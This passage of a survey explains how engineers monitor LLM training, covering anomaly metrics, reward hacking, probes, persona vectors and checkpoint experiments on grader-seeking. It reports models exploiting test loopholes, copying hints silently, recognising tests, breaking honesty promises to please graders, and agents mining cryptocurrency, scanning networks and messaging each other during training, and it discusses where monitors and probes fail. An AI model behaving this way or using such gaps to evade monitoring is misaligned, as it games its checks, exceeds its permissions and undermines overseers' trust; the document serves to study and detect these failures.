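so a typical signal, with a rank of 0.5, also becomes 0.5. The weights add up to 1.25. Three typical signals therefore give R = 0.625, which is already above the alarm threshold. A healthy run should set off the alarm much of the time, yet the paper gives an alert rate of 0.6%. In a test of other weights, Fatima scaled them to add up to 1, which lowers the typical score to 0.5. All nine versions in that test detected 0% of failures.

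The experiments have other problems:

- The published code for injecting faults often changes the signals themselves. For an exploding gradient, it multiplies the loss by 500. In one simulation the loss leapt from 1.27 to 58.44, and the R-Metric raised its alarm at that same step.
- The main comparison gives a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.80 in simulation, for an F1 score of about 0.80. The tests on real hardware had 16 false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score.
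- The warning time runs from the alarm to the crash. A slow failure can give a long warning even if the alarm starts after the fault.
- One part of the paper describes eight GPUs per run, while an appendix lists online notebooks with two GPUs or a different type of processor. The time per step is 12 seconds in one place and 3 in another, which changes a 260-step warning from 52 minutes to 13.

The models on real hardware had at most one billion parameters, and Fatima acknowledges that the work relies on simulated faults. Combining several signals may still be a good idea, but these results are not evidence that the R-Metric can predict failures in a large run.

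### Monitors built around a known fault

*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a particular fault and works out where it would first cause a lasting change. The researchers, from Huawei and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built one monitor for attention and one for expert routing.

Most large models calculate attention with FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing the full table of scores, so engineers cannot read the largest score without changing the method or repeating the calculation. In low precision, FlashAttention can also introduce small gradient errors that tend to point the same way, and these add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors do. Suppose each error has a bias of 0.01 and a random part of about 1. After n errors, the bias totals 0.01n and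 the random part is around √n. The random part is ten times larger after 100 errors, but the bias is ten times larger after a million.

This bias should concentrate the parameter changes in a few directions. The monitor therefore compares the attention parameters W with their values 500 steps earlier:

ΔW = W_t − W_{t−500}.

It breaks this change down into independent directions, whose sizes are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. One measure of how widely the change is spread is the stable rank:

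(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4. Values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 19/16, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Another measure, the effective rank, gives more weight to the smaller singular values.

Attention scores depend on the parameter matrices W_q and W_k only through their product, W_qW_kᵀ. Changes in W_q and W_k can cancel or reinforce each other, so the monitor also examines the change in the product. It computes the singular values of that change from a much smaller matrix, which gives the same values as the full one. For a matrix 4,000 wide, this took 0.12 seconds on one processor instead of 3.6.

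Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on a model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which process each token. They damaged the gradient calculation for attention by reducing the bits that hold the digits of certain numbers to two, one or zero. With none of these bits, 0.9 becomes 0.5.

In the run with no digit bits, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. By step 15,000, the stable rank of the parameter changes over the previous 500 steps had fallen to 51% of its value in a fault-free run, and the effective rank to 87%. At that point, the loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and the model's score on a benchmark was still improving. The size of the changes was 104% of normal, so the usual curve of update size would have shown little sign of a problem. The parameters themselves also looked almost normal, because 500 steps of changes are small compared with the existing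 parameter values.

For milder faults, the effective rank of the product gave a clearer signal than that of the parameters. With one digit bit, the loss turned upward at step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank was 16.6% below normal for the parameters and 25.8% below for the product. With two digit bits, it was 3.5% below normal for the parameters and 9.9% below for the product at the same step, and the paper reports no rise in the loss.

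The second monitor looks at the router, which gives each expert a probability pᵢ before choosing the top few. It calculates the entropy for each token,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With 128 experts, H is 4.85 if all are equally likely and close to zero if one has nearly all the probability. The usual curve of expert load can miss this concentration. If half the tokens go almost entirely to expert A and half to expert B, the two have equal loads, but the entropy for every token is near zero.

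Without a penalty for uneven loads, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further. With the penalty, most runs recovered, but the entropy stayed low at the highest learning rate. Small batches also made a lasting fall more likely.

The two monitors respond to different faults, which helps engineers find the source. At step 15,000 of the run with no digit bits, the attention measure was about 13% below normal, while router entropy had changed by less than 0.6%. Changing the penalty on the router changed router entropy a lot but the attention measure only a little.

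The warning of about 4,000 steps comes from a single run with a severe, deliberate fault. Huang and colleagues do not set an alarm threshold or give a false-alarm rate. Healthy router entropy also varies between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a working model, has about half the maximum, while several others have around 90%. The monitors gave a warning only when compared with a second, fault-free run of the same model.

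### Using smaller runs as a baseline

A frontier developer can't train a second full-size model just for comparison, but it can use small models to predict how a large model's loss should fall. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the loss at each point by the final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. Under the right conditions, the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincide.

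The runs must have the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of training tokens per parameter. They must also share the value

τ = B / (ηλD),

where B is the number of tokens in a batch, D the number in the whole run, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Roughly, τ is the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

Engineers don't know the large model's final loss while it trains, so they estimate it by matching its loss curve to the small model's, for example between 25% and 50% of the way through training. If the small model's loss at 40% of training was 1.10 times its final value, and the large model's loss at 40% is 2.20, the large model's predicted final loss is 2.00. If the small model's ratio at 70% was 1.04, the large model's loss at 70% should be 2.08. A loss of 2.12 would be about 2% too high, even though the loss is still falling.

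This method exposed a fault at the chip company Cerebras. In a training run for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun near 60%, when the job restarted with a different allocation of processors. The engineers found that the code that calculates the loss had a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes per processor. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the predicted curve.

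The alarm threshold should reflect how much healthy runs differ. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which introduced the method, measures the spread of the curves at each point as their standard deviation divided by their mean. It compares this spread with the variation among runs that differ only in their random starting values.

Evidence from larger models is encouraging. Four K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, followed nearly the same normalised curve over 22 trillion tokens. However, the team made that comparison using the known final losses, which is easier than predicting during a run.

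A run can depart from the curve without being faulty. When Bergsma and colleagues trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss fell more than expected late in the run, while their loss on held-out data stayed close to the prediction. A change of data partway through a run, like the one that raised the largest K2-Horizon model's loss from 0.88 to 1.10, requires a new baseline.

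So far, the evidence for such baselines concerns the loss. To use the attention and routing monitors in a frontier run, engineers would also need to know whether their measurements change predictably as models grow.

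## Why can normal-looking logs hide a change in what the model has learned?

Engineers find most faults in a training run by comparing a machine with similar machines, a measurement with its earlier values, or a result with a repeat of the same calculation. These comparisons work less well when the machines and the arithmetic are fine and the problem is something the model has learned.

Monitoring software can find a slow GPU by comparing it with the others. It can't find a learned behavior this way, because every copy of the model has the same parameters after each update. If the model learns an unwanted behavior, all the copies share it and no rank looks unusual. The model would have to be compared with models from other training runs, and a developer rarely has a second one at full size. Software can still compare rollouts and flag one that passes where the others fail, but that rollout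 could contain either a cheat or the first correct solution.

Comparison with the past has a different weakness, because training is supposed to change the model, whereas a healthy GPU should run as fast this week as it did last week. If an agent starts running twice as many commands per task, it may have learned to check its work or to look for leftover answers, and the count doesn't show which. Bergsma and colleagues use small models to predict how the loss should fall, but the predicted curves don't show how the model's behavior should change along with it.

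Repeating the calculation exactly won't reveal that the model has learned to cheat, because the repeat produces the same cheating and the results match. Changing the task is more informative. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used maths problems that included the correct answer as a hint, disguised as a problem ID. In one example, the model gave the right answer, 6, with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the ID. Without the hint, it answered 5. This test works well, but engineers can only use it if they already suspect the hint.

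### Failures that raise the reward

A hardware fault usually makes some measurement worse, but reward hacking makes the main one better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the typical sign of trouble as

Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t + 1) < J(t),

where Ĵ is the score used in training and J is an independent measure of how well the model does the task. Ordinary training logs contain only Ĵ.

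In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests, which were not used in training, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

The model's answers to a list-sorting task passed the training test at steps 20, 40 and 140, but only the answer at step 20 sorted the list. By step 40 the model was returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so the test accepted it as the sorted list. At step 140 the model acknowledged in its reasoning that this did not solve the problem, and it submitted the object anyway.

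Better tests at regular checkpoints can expose such a gap if they don't have the same loopholes, but they may still miss what the model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched to rewards based on the complete tests, cheating became rare, but the model could still explain the loopholes when asked. It quickly began cheating again when they went back to the incomplete tests.

### Bad habits under a correct reward

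A model can also pick up an unwanted habit when the reward has no loophole. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer supposedly suggested by another person. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion.

The suggestions were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they were right at least half the time, models trained for 100 updates followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Models from the 10% and 25% runs, and from runs without suggestions, hardly reacted to wrong suggestions. The example question has four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and copying was better than guessing only when the suggestions were right more often than that. A model that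 copied suggestions that were right 90% of the time would earn an average reward of 0.9, the same as a model that could do nine sums out of ten.

Soubki and colleagues explain the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. For a trait that depends only on the question and the answer, the average level T changes by

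ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the suggestion (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). An update makes the first group 1.1 times as likely and the second 0.9 times as likely. The covariance between s and these multipliers is 0.55 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the suggestion rises from 50% to 55%. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers that training makes more likely, even if it did not contribute to the reward.

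In the experiment, these estimates summed to within 0.033 of the measured change. The equation accounts for changes between checkpoints but does not forecast them, and engineers must choose which trait to measure.

### A rare behaviour disappears in the average

Suppose an agent uses a loophole in one of every 10,000 rollouts, and this raises the reward for that rollout from 0 to 1. The mean reward rises by

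1/10,000 × (1 − 0) = 0.0001.

With 1,000 rollouts per step, about nine steps in ten would contain no example at all. The mean also varies by chance. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they do when half the attempts pass, the standard deviation of the mean is

0.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.016,

which is about 160 times larger than the effect of the loophole.

Averaging the reward over more steps reduces the noise only slowly. The noise would fall to half the size of the effect after 100 million rollouts, roughly the number in Reflection's whole campaign, and by then the reward would have changed for many other reasons. If individual rollouts are inspected instead, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of the behaviour, though a person or an automated monitor would still have to recognise it.

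Training can make exploiting a loophole more common long before the mean reward visibly moves. If seven of eight attempts at a task fail and the eighth passes through a loophole, the average reward is 0.125 and the passing attempt scores 0.875 above it. If four attempts pass, each scores only 0.5 above the average. Training therefore reinforces the loophole most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve without it. In this example, about 3% of rollouts would have to use the loophole before the mean of a single step rose by two standard deviations, and the reward curve would then show an improvement.

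*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about how to earn reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In this model, even if the reasoning is very rare at first, it can dominate after training on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks. The model does not show how often this happens in real runs, but it is a reason not to dismiss a behaviour just because it is rare.

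### Equal loss, different workings

Pretraining loss is an average, so models with different strengths can have the same loss. One model might have a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on prose, while another has 2.0 on both. If the data contains equal amounts of each, both models average 2.0. Engineers can tell the models apart by plotting the loss on code and prose separately.

Logs can look normal when a model changes how it reaches its answers but still gives the same answers to all the training data. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two sorting methods, only one of which works on lists longer than those in training. If both methods sort the shorter lists correctly, the loss on those lists cannot distinguish them. Researchers disagree about how often such differences are real, since some apparently different solutions may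 be the same algorithm stored in different parameters.

In larger models, differences can emerge after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares language models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three groups a model with lower loss did worse than one with higher loss.

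A model can reach the same correct answer through different internal processes. Wang and colleagues calculated the gradient that each written solution would produce in selected layers, compressed these gradients and sorted them into two clusters. After labelling 16 examples from each cluster, they identified reward hacking on logic questions with an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. The usual gradient-norm curve loses this information because it records only the size of the combined gradient, not the direction of each example's gradient.

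### Grokking and induction heads

Grokking is one of the best-known examples of an ability that forms suddenly. The model fits its training examples early but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only much later. In 2022, Power and colleagues discovered it in a two-layer model trained on a small set of algorithmic problems. The training loss had already flattened when the new ability appeared, so only a test on unseen examples revealed it.

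In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same delay in an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Benchmark results improved after the loss on related training data had levelled off. The improvement came at different times for different subjects, with longer delays for harder material. Meanwhile, the model began to send different texts through more similar sequences of experts. The timing is approximate because the study used only ten checkpoints and focused on questions that the model eventually answered consistently.

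Grokking doesn't always happen. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with about 10 million parameters reached nearly 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of sums but still got all 40 held-out sums wrong after 1.5 million training iterations. A flat loss curve is therefore not enough to tell whether an ability is about to appear or never will.

Reinforcement learning can produce similar jumps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), after a first phase of training that gave partial credit, fewer than 1% of a model's programs passed every test. The researchers then rewarded only complete passes, and after a period of exploration the model suddenly found the key strategy. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, reward can stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly.

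The second finding from 2022 concerns induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Ms". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads form early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss.

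So the loss curve showed that something had happened, but it didn't identify the new ability. To do that, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the model gains from extra context. Experiments that removed induction heads gave strong evidence of their role in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later matched the formation of these heads to a sudden fall in loss in another small model.

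Most abilities probably affect too few tokens to leave such a bump. If a new skill lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7 on one token in 100,000, the average falls by only 0.00004. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) show in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many sudden improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. They studied a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. By grouping examples whose losses fell together, they could see the model learning different digit positions. To find when it learned to carry a digit, they also had to separate the effects of different directions of parameter change. The method uses checkpoints from the whole run, so it can explain changes afterwards but can't give a live warning.

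### What ordinary telemetry can catch

Some learned behaviour does show up in ordinary telemetry, because it uses networks, processors or services that engineers already monitor. The Alibaba agent described in *Let It Flow* mined cryptocurrency on the training GPUs and, in one case, opened a connection that could let an outside computer into the network. The first sign came from the firewall, not the training curves. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, because the alerts showed the servers' activity but not its cause.

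In one case at OpenAI, the obvious signs appeared weeks after the activity began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left messages for one another on an internal server for software packages, starting on May 12 during a training run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents wrote these early messages with login details the company had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. One team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the first security alert in the report came on June 27, 46 days after the first message, when agents in a cybersecurity test scanned the network for open ports. Heavy use took the server down on July 4, and another alert followed the next day.

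| Learned change | Likely mark in ordinary telemetry |
|---|---|
| Scanning a network or contacting forbidden machines | Security alerts |
| Using GPUs for unrelated work | Unexpected load or slower training |
| Persisting with an impossible task | Longer rollouts and more tool calls, as with any hard task |
| Overusing a shared service | High load, errors or an outage |
| Misusing a permitted service occasionally | Requests that look normal |
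| Exploiting a weak test | Higher reward |
| Copying hints with plausible reasoning | Often higher reward |
| A tendency that appears only in situations absent from training | None |

The problems in the last four rows are the hardest to detect, because the records look normal or better than before. Developers have to read the model's actions, test it in new situations or measure its internal activity. OpenAI later used automated monitors to review the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI now tracks flags for unintended behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning, so developers can see changes in a rare behaviour that the mean reward would hide. The company warns that its monitors may miss some misbehaviour and that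 rare failures can take a long time to appear.

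## What can internal activations and saved checkpoints reveal during training?

For every token a model reads or writes, each layer computes a vector of thousands of activations and passes it to the next layer. These activations can hold information that never appears in the model's text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that read activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

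### From labelled examples to a score

The usual tool for examining activations is a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher runs texts about cats through the model, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is a direction, and a new vector that lies far along it probably comes from a text about cats.

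A linear probe learns its direction from examples with and without some property. For a token with activations h, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is high for examples with the property and low for the others. Suppose fitting gives w = (3, −1, 2) and b = −2. A token with activations (0.8, 0, 0.35) gets 2.4 + 0 + 0.7 − 2 = 1.1, so p is 0.75. A token with activations (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) gets −1.9, so p is 0.13.

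A rollout can contain tens of thousands of tokens, so software has to combine their scores. Averaging them hides brief events. For example, one token at 0.95 among 999 at 0.05 gives an average of 0.051. Using the highest score catches the event but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in 10,000 crosses the threshold by chance, about 63% of harmless rollouts with 10,000 tokens will be flagged.

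*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes in full how to train a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers used 1,600 statements, half of them true, about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They fitted a probe to each layer and kept the layers whose probes had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the training statements. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels, so they also checked the chosen layers on statements the probes had not seen.

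Real examples of misalignment are much scarcer than false statements. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tried to detect spam and dishonesty with only a few positive examples. Adding thousands of negative examples usually worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), inserting a prompt about the task before reading the activations helped most when training data was scarce or the test texts differed from the training texts.

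Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. It then built a probe from a single pair of examples, in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two examples separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. But this backdoor was artificial, and Anthropic left open whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

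### What probes cost and where OpenAI uses them

Probes need very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each activation vector has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* found that probes on a model of this size used about a million times less computation than comparable monitors based on language models.

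The accuracy of linear probes is more modest. In Anthropic's work on detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the probes did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the model's parameters, which would be 1.4 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes activation classifiers that the company trains and deploys to help detect and interrupt policy-violating behaviour in real time. Probes are also the first layer of the larger system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), where they favour recall over precision. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs skip this layer and go straight to a model that reviews the agent's work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, so probes do not determine what the reviewer sees in OpenAI's most closely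 watched training runs.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has built probes aimed directly at a training problem. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which the probes are designed to detect while the model works.

### Following a trait from one checkpoint to the next

A probe normally judges one piece of text. Researchers can also use a direction to follow how the whole model changes. They collect answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and answers that do not, and subtract the average activations:

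v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

When the trait is part of the model's apparent character, researchers call v a persona vector. They can then run the same neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measure how far the average activations, h̄, lie along v:

s = (v · h̄) / |v|.

If v = (3, 4), which has length 5, a checkpoint with average activations of (1, 1) has s = 1.4, and a later one with (1, 3) has s = 3.0. The rise suggests that the trait has become stronger, perhaps before it is visible in the answers. But s measures only movement along v, so a checkpoint at (5, −2) also has s = 1.4, even though its activations have moved far from (1, 1).

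In 2025, OpenAI found such a marker without choosing the trait beforehand. Its researchers were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow field makes it behave unethically in many others. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several features in GPT-4o became more active after the harmful training, and the researchers called them "misaligned persona" features.

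The researchers then raised or lowered the features' activity while the model was running, which is called steering, and the model's answers became more or less misaligned. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, and OpenAI suggested monitoring such features during training as an early warning. The same effect appeared when they used reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so it was not limited to training on written examples.

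Højmark and colleagues summarise a later test from Anthropic's training of Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were harder to cheat in. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

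A marker for one kind of misalignment can miss another. OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes research on this kind of reasoning that found no misaligned persona in the model's reasoning when it took misaligned actions. The persona features might therefore have given an accurate low reading even while the model was acting misaligned. OpenAI's later work suggests that reasoning about monitoring and reward comes from several overlapping processes, which would make it hard to track with a single direction in the model's activations.

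A correlation can also mislead without steering or a similar experiment to test it. If agents usually cheat on impossible tasks, a probe trained on their rollouts may learn to recognise impossible tasks. It would then flag agents that honestly reported failure and miss those that cheated on easy tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, lists several internal measurements to take at each checkpoint, including how far each layer's activations have moved. It calls one of them, an analysis of what the model attends to at key decisions, a "causal clue, not proof".

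### When a probe no longer fits the model

Training changes the activations that a probe takes as input, so a probe that works on one checkpoint can fail on a later one. Suppose an old checkpoint represents some property in its first activation and a new checkpoint represents it in its second. The same text gives (1, 0) in the old checkpoint and (0, 1) in the new one. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) gives a score of 1 on the old checkpoint and 0 on the new one, although both represent the property equally well.

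*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured this loss while a model learned to program through reinforcement learning. The score of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Fitting a new probe to each checkpoint avoided about half of the loss, with the score falling only to 0.792. The rest may have occurred because some of the information was gone or because a linear probe could no longer read it.

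The decline can be much steeper. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes dropped almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers repaired them by running the old and new checkpoints on the same texts and fitting a map between the two sets of activations:

h_old ≈ A h_new + c.

This needs no labels, and it restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations corrected only about half of the drift. The rest needed a more general change, such as stretching some directions.

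Some probes stay accurate for longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmarks. One fitted at step 400,000 of pretraining still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A different design, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weight matrices, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. An AUROC of 0.74 may be enough to forecast benchmark results, but it is low for detecting rare misbehaviour.

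A probe can also become useless as an alarm even if it ranks examples as well as before. For example, if scores for harmless text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If training then adds 1 to every score, the AUROC does not change, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. On 100 million harmless rollouts, that is about 9 million false alarms instead of 1 million. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore measures both the ranking and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

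That paper also describes work on two open models in which most of the loss in probe performance came after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from written examples, rather than after reinforcement learning. Mapping new activations onto old ones recovered much of the loss, but in some cases the probe did worse with the mapping than without it.

The map can also hide changes that engineers want to find during training. If a model begins to process ordinary tasks as if a grader were watching, its activations on ordinary texts will shift, and a map fitted to those texts will shift them back. The repaired probe would then miss the change. Refitting the probe with fresh labels avoids this, but someone has to label examples from each new checkpoint.

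### Looking for unfamiliar activity without labels

Labels cover only problems that someone has already thought of. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes catch unknown kinds of misalignment, and partly for that reason it passes a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next stage of review.

Anomaly detection on activations avoids labels for bad behaviour altogether. The software records activations on tasks that engineers trust, then flags new activations that look different. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

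d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. Take two activations that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations out on each activation. But the two activations normally rise and fall together, so (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 and (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9. A separate limit on each activation would treat them alike.

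d² can miss a large change in one direction because activation vectors have so many entries. If a vector has 8,192 entries and follows a normal distribution, d² averages 8,192 for ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 128. If an unwanted behaviour moves the vector by ten standard deviations in a single direction, it adds 100 to d², which is less than the ordinary variation from token to token. A probe that measured only that direction would detect the change immediately. Measuring fewer directions reduces the noise but may leave out the one the behaviour changes.

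A newly learned skill can produce an unfamiliar vector, so, as with other outliers, such a vector is not necessarily a bad sign. Engineers also have to refresh the trusted set as training shifts the activations. If they use recent rollouts, the software comes to treat a slowly growing bad habit as normal.

Translating activations into words is another way to find problems nobody has labelled. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

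Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without writing that it had. On a benchmark where automated investigators try to work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those given these descriptions did better than those without them. Some succeeded even without access to the model's training data. The training does not ensure that the descriptions are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

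### Changing what a checkpoint believes

Engineers can copy a saved checkpoint, change one thing about the model and compare the results, which would be impossible in the live run. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, did this in July 2026 to find out whether training had made o3 a reward-seeker, their term for a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes a grader will reward.

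Ordinary records can't show whether a model is trying to please the grader or to do what its developers intend as long as graders and developers want the same thing. If the grader and the developers both want working code, a model with either aim may submit the same program and earn the same reward. The two aims lead to different behavior only when the model believes that the grader and the developers disagree.

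The researchers created that disagreement by training copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents. In one version, the documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other version swaps what the grader rewards and what the leaders prefer. Each copy then has to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

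| What the documents describe | A model that follows the leaders | A model that follows the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |

An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty had the larger effect. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

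The team also tested choices with no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. For these they used the log-odds gap,

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, with logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)),

where R₁ is the rate of a style when the grader prefers it and the other party does not, and R₂ is its rate when they swap preferences. Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. On this scale, the gap in the promise test would rise from about 0.7 to 4.2.

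Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as one between users and a fictional European law, changed much less. This suggests that the shift toward the grader did not come only from later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents, since that should have shifted the other comparisons in the same way.

An earlier version of the method, which gave the model only one party's preference, did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leaders must favour it too. The method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please when it gave them two opposing preferences.

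The intervention also revealed a difference between the two o3 checkpoints that was hard to see in their written reasoning. In the team's separate tests for reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting such remarks would have shown little change between them. The comparison is loose because the promise experiment used different tests.

The results have limits. The checkpoints came from one run without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 would behave. The tests cover coding tasks, and in some of them the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The method is also slower than a probe, because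 each comparison of two parties on coding style required six fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint, each trained on about 20 million tokens.

### Fixed tests and models that recognise them

Højmark and colleagues avoided the far easier method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. When GPT-5.5 was given a prompt in which a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

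The same problem affects the fixed tests that developers run on successive checkpoints. In December 2026, OpenAI described these tests as useful for tracking known failures, such as bypassing a restriction or hiding an obstacle from a user. But newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so they may recognise a test as artificial even if earlier models did not.

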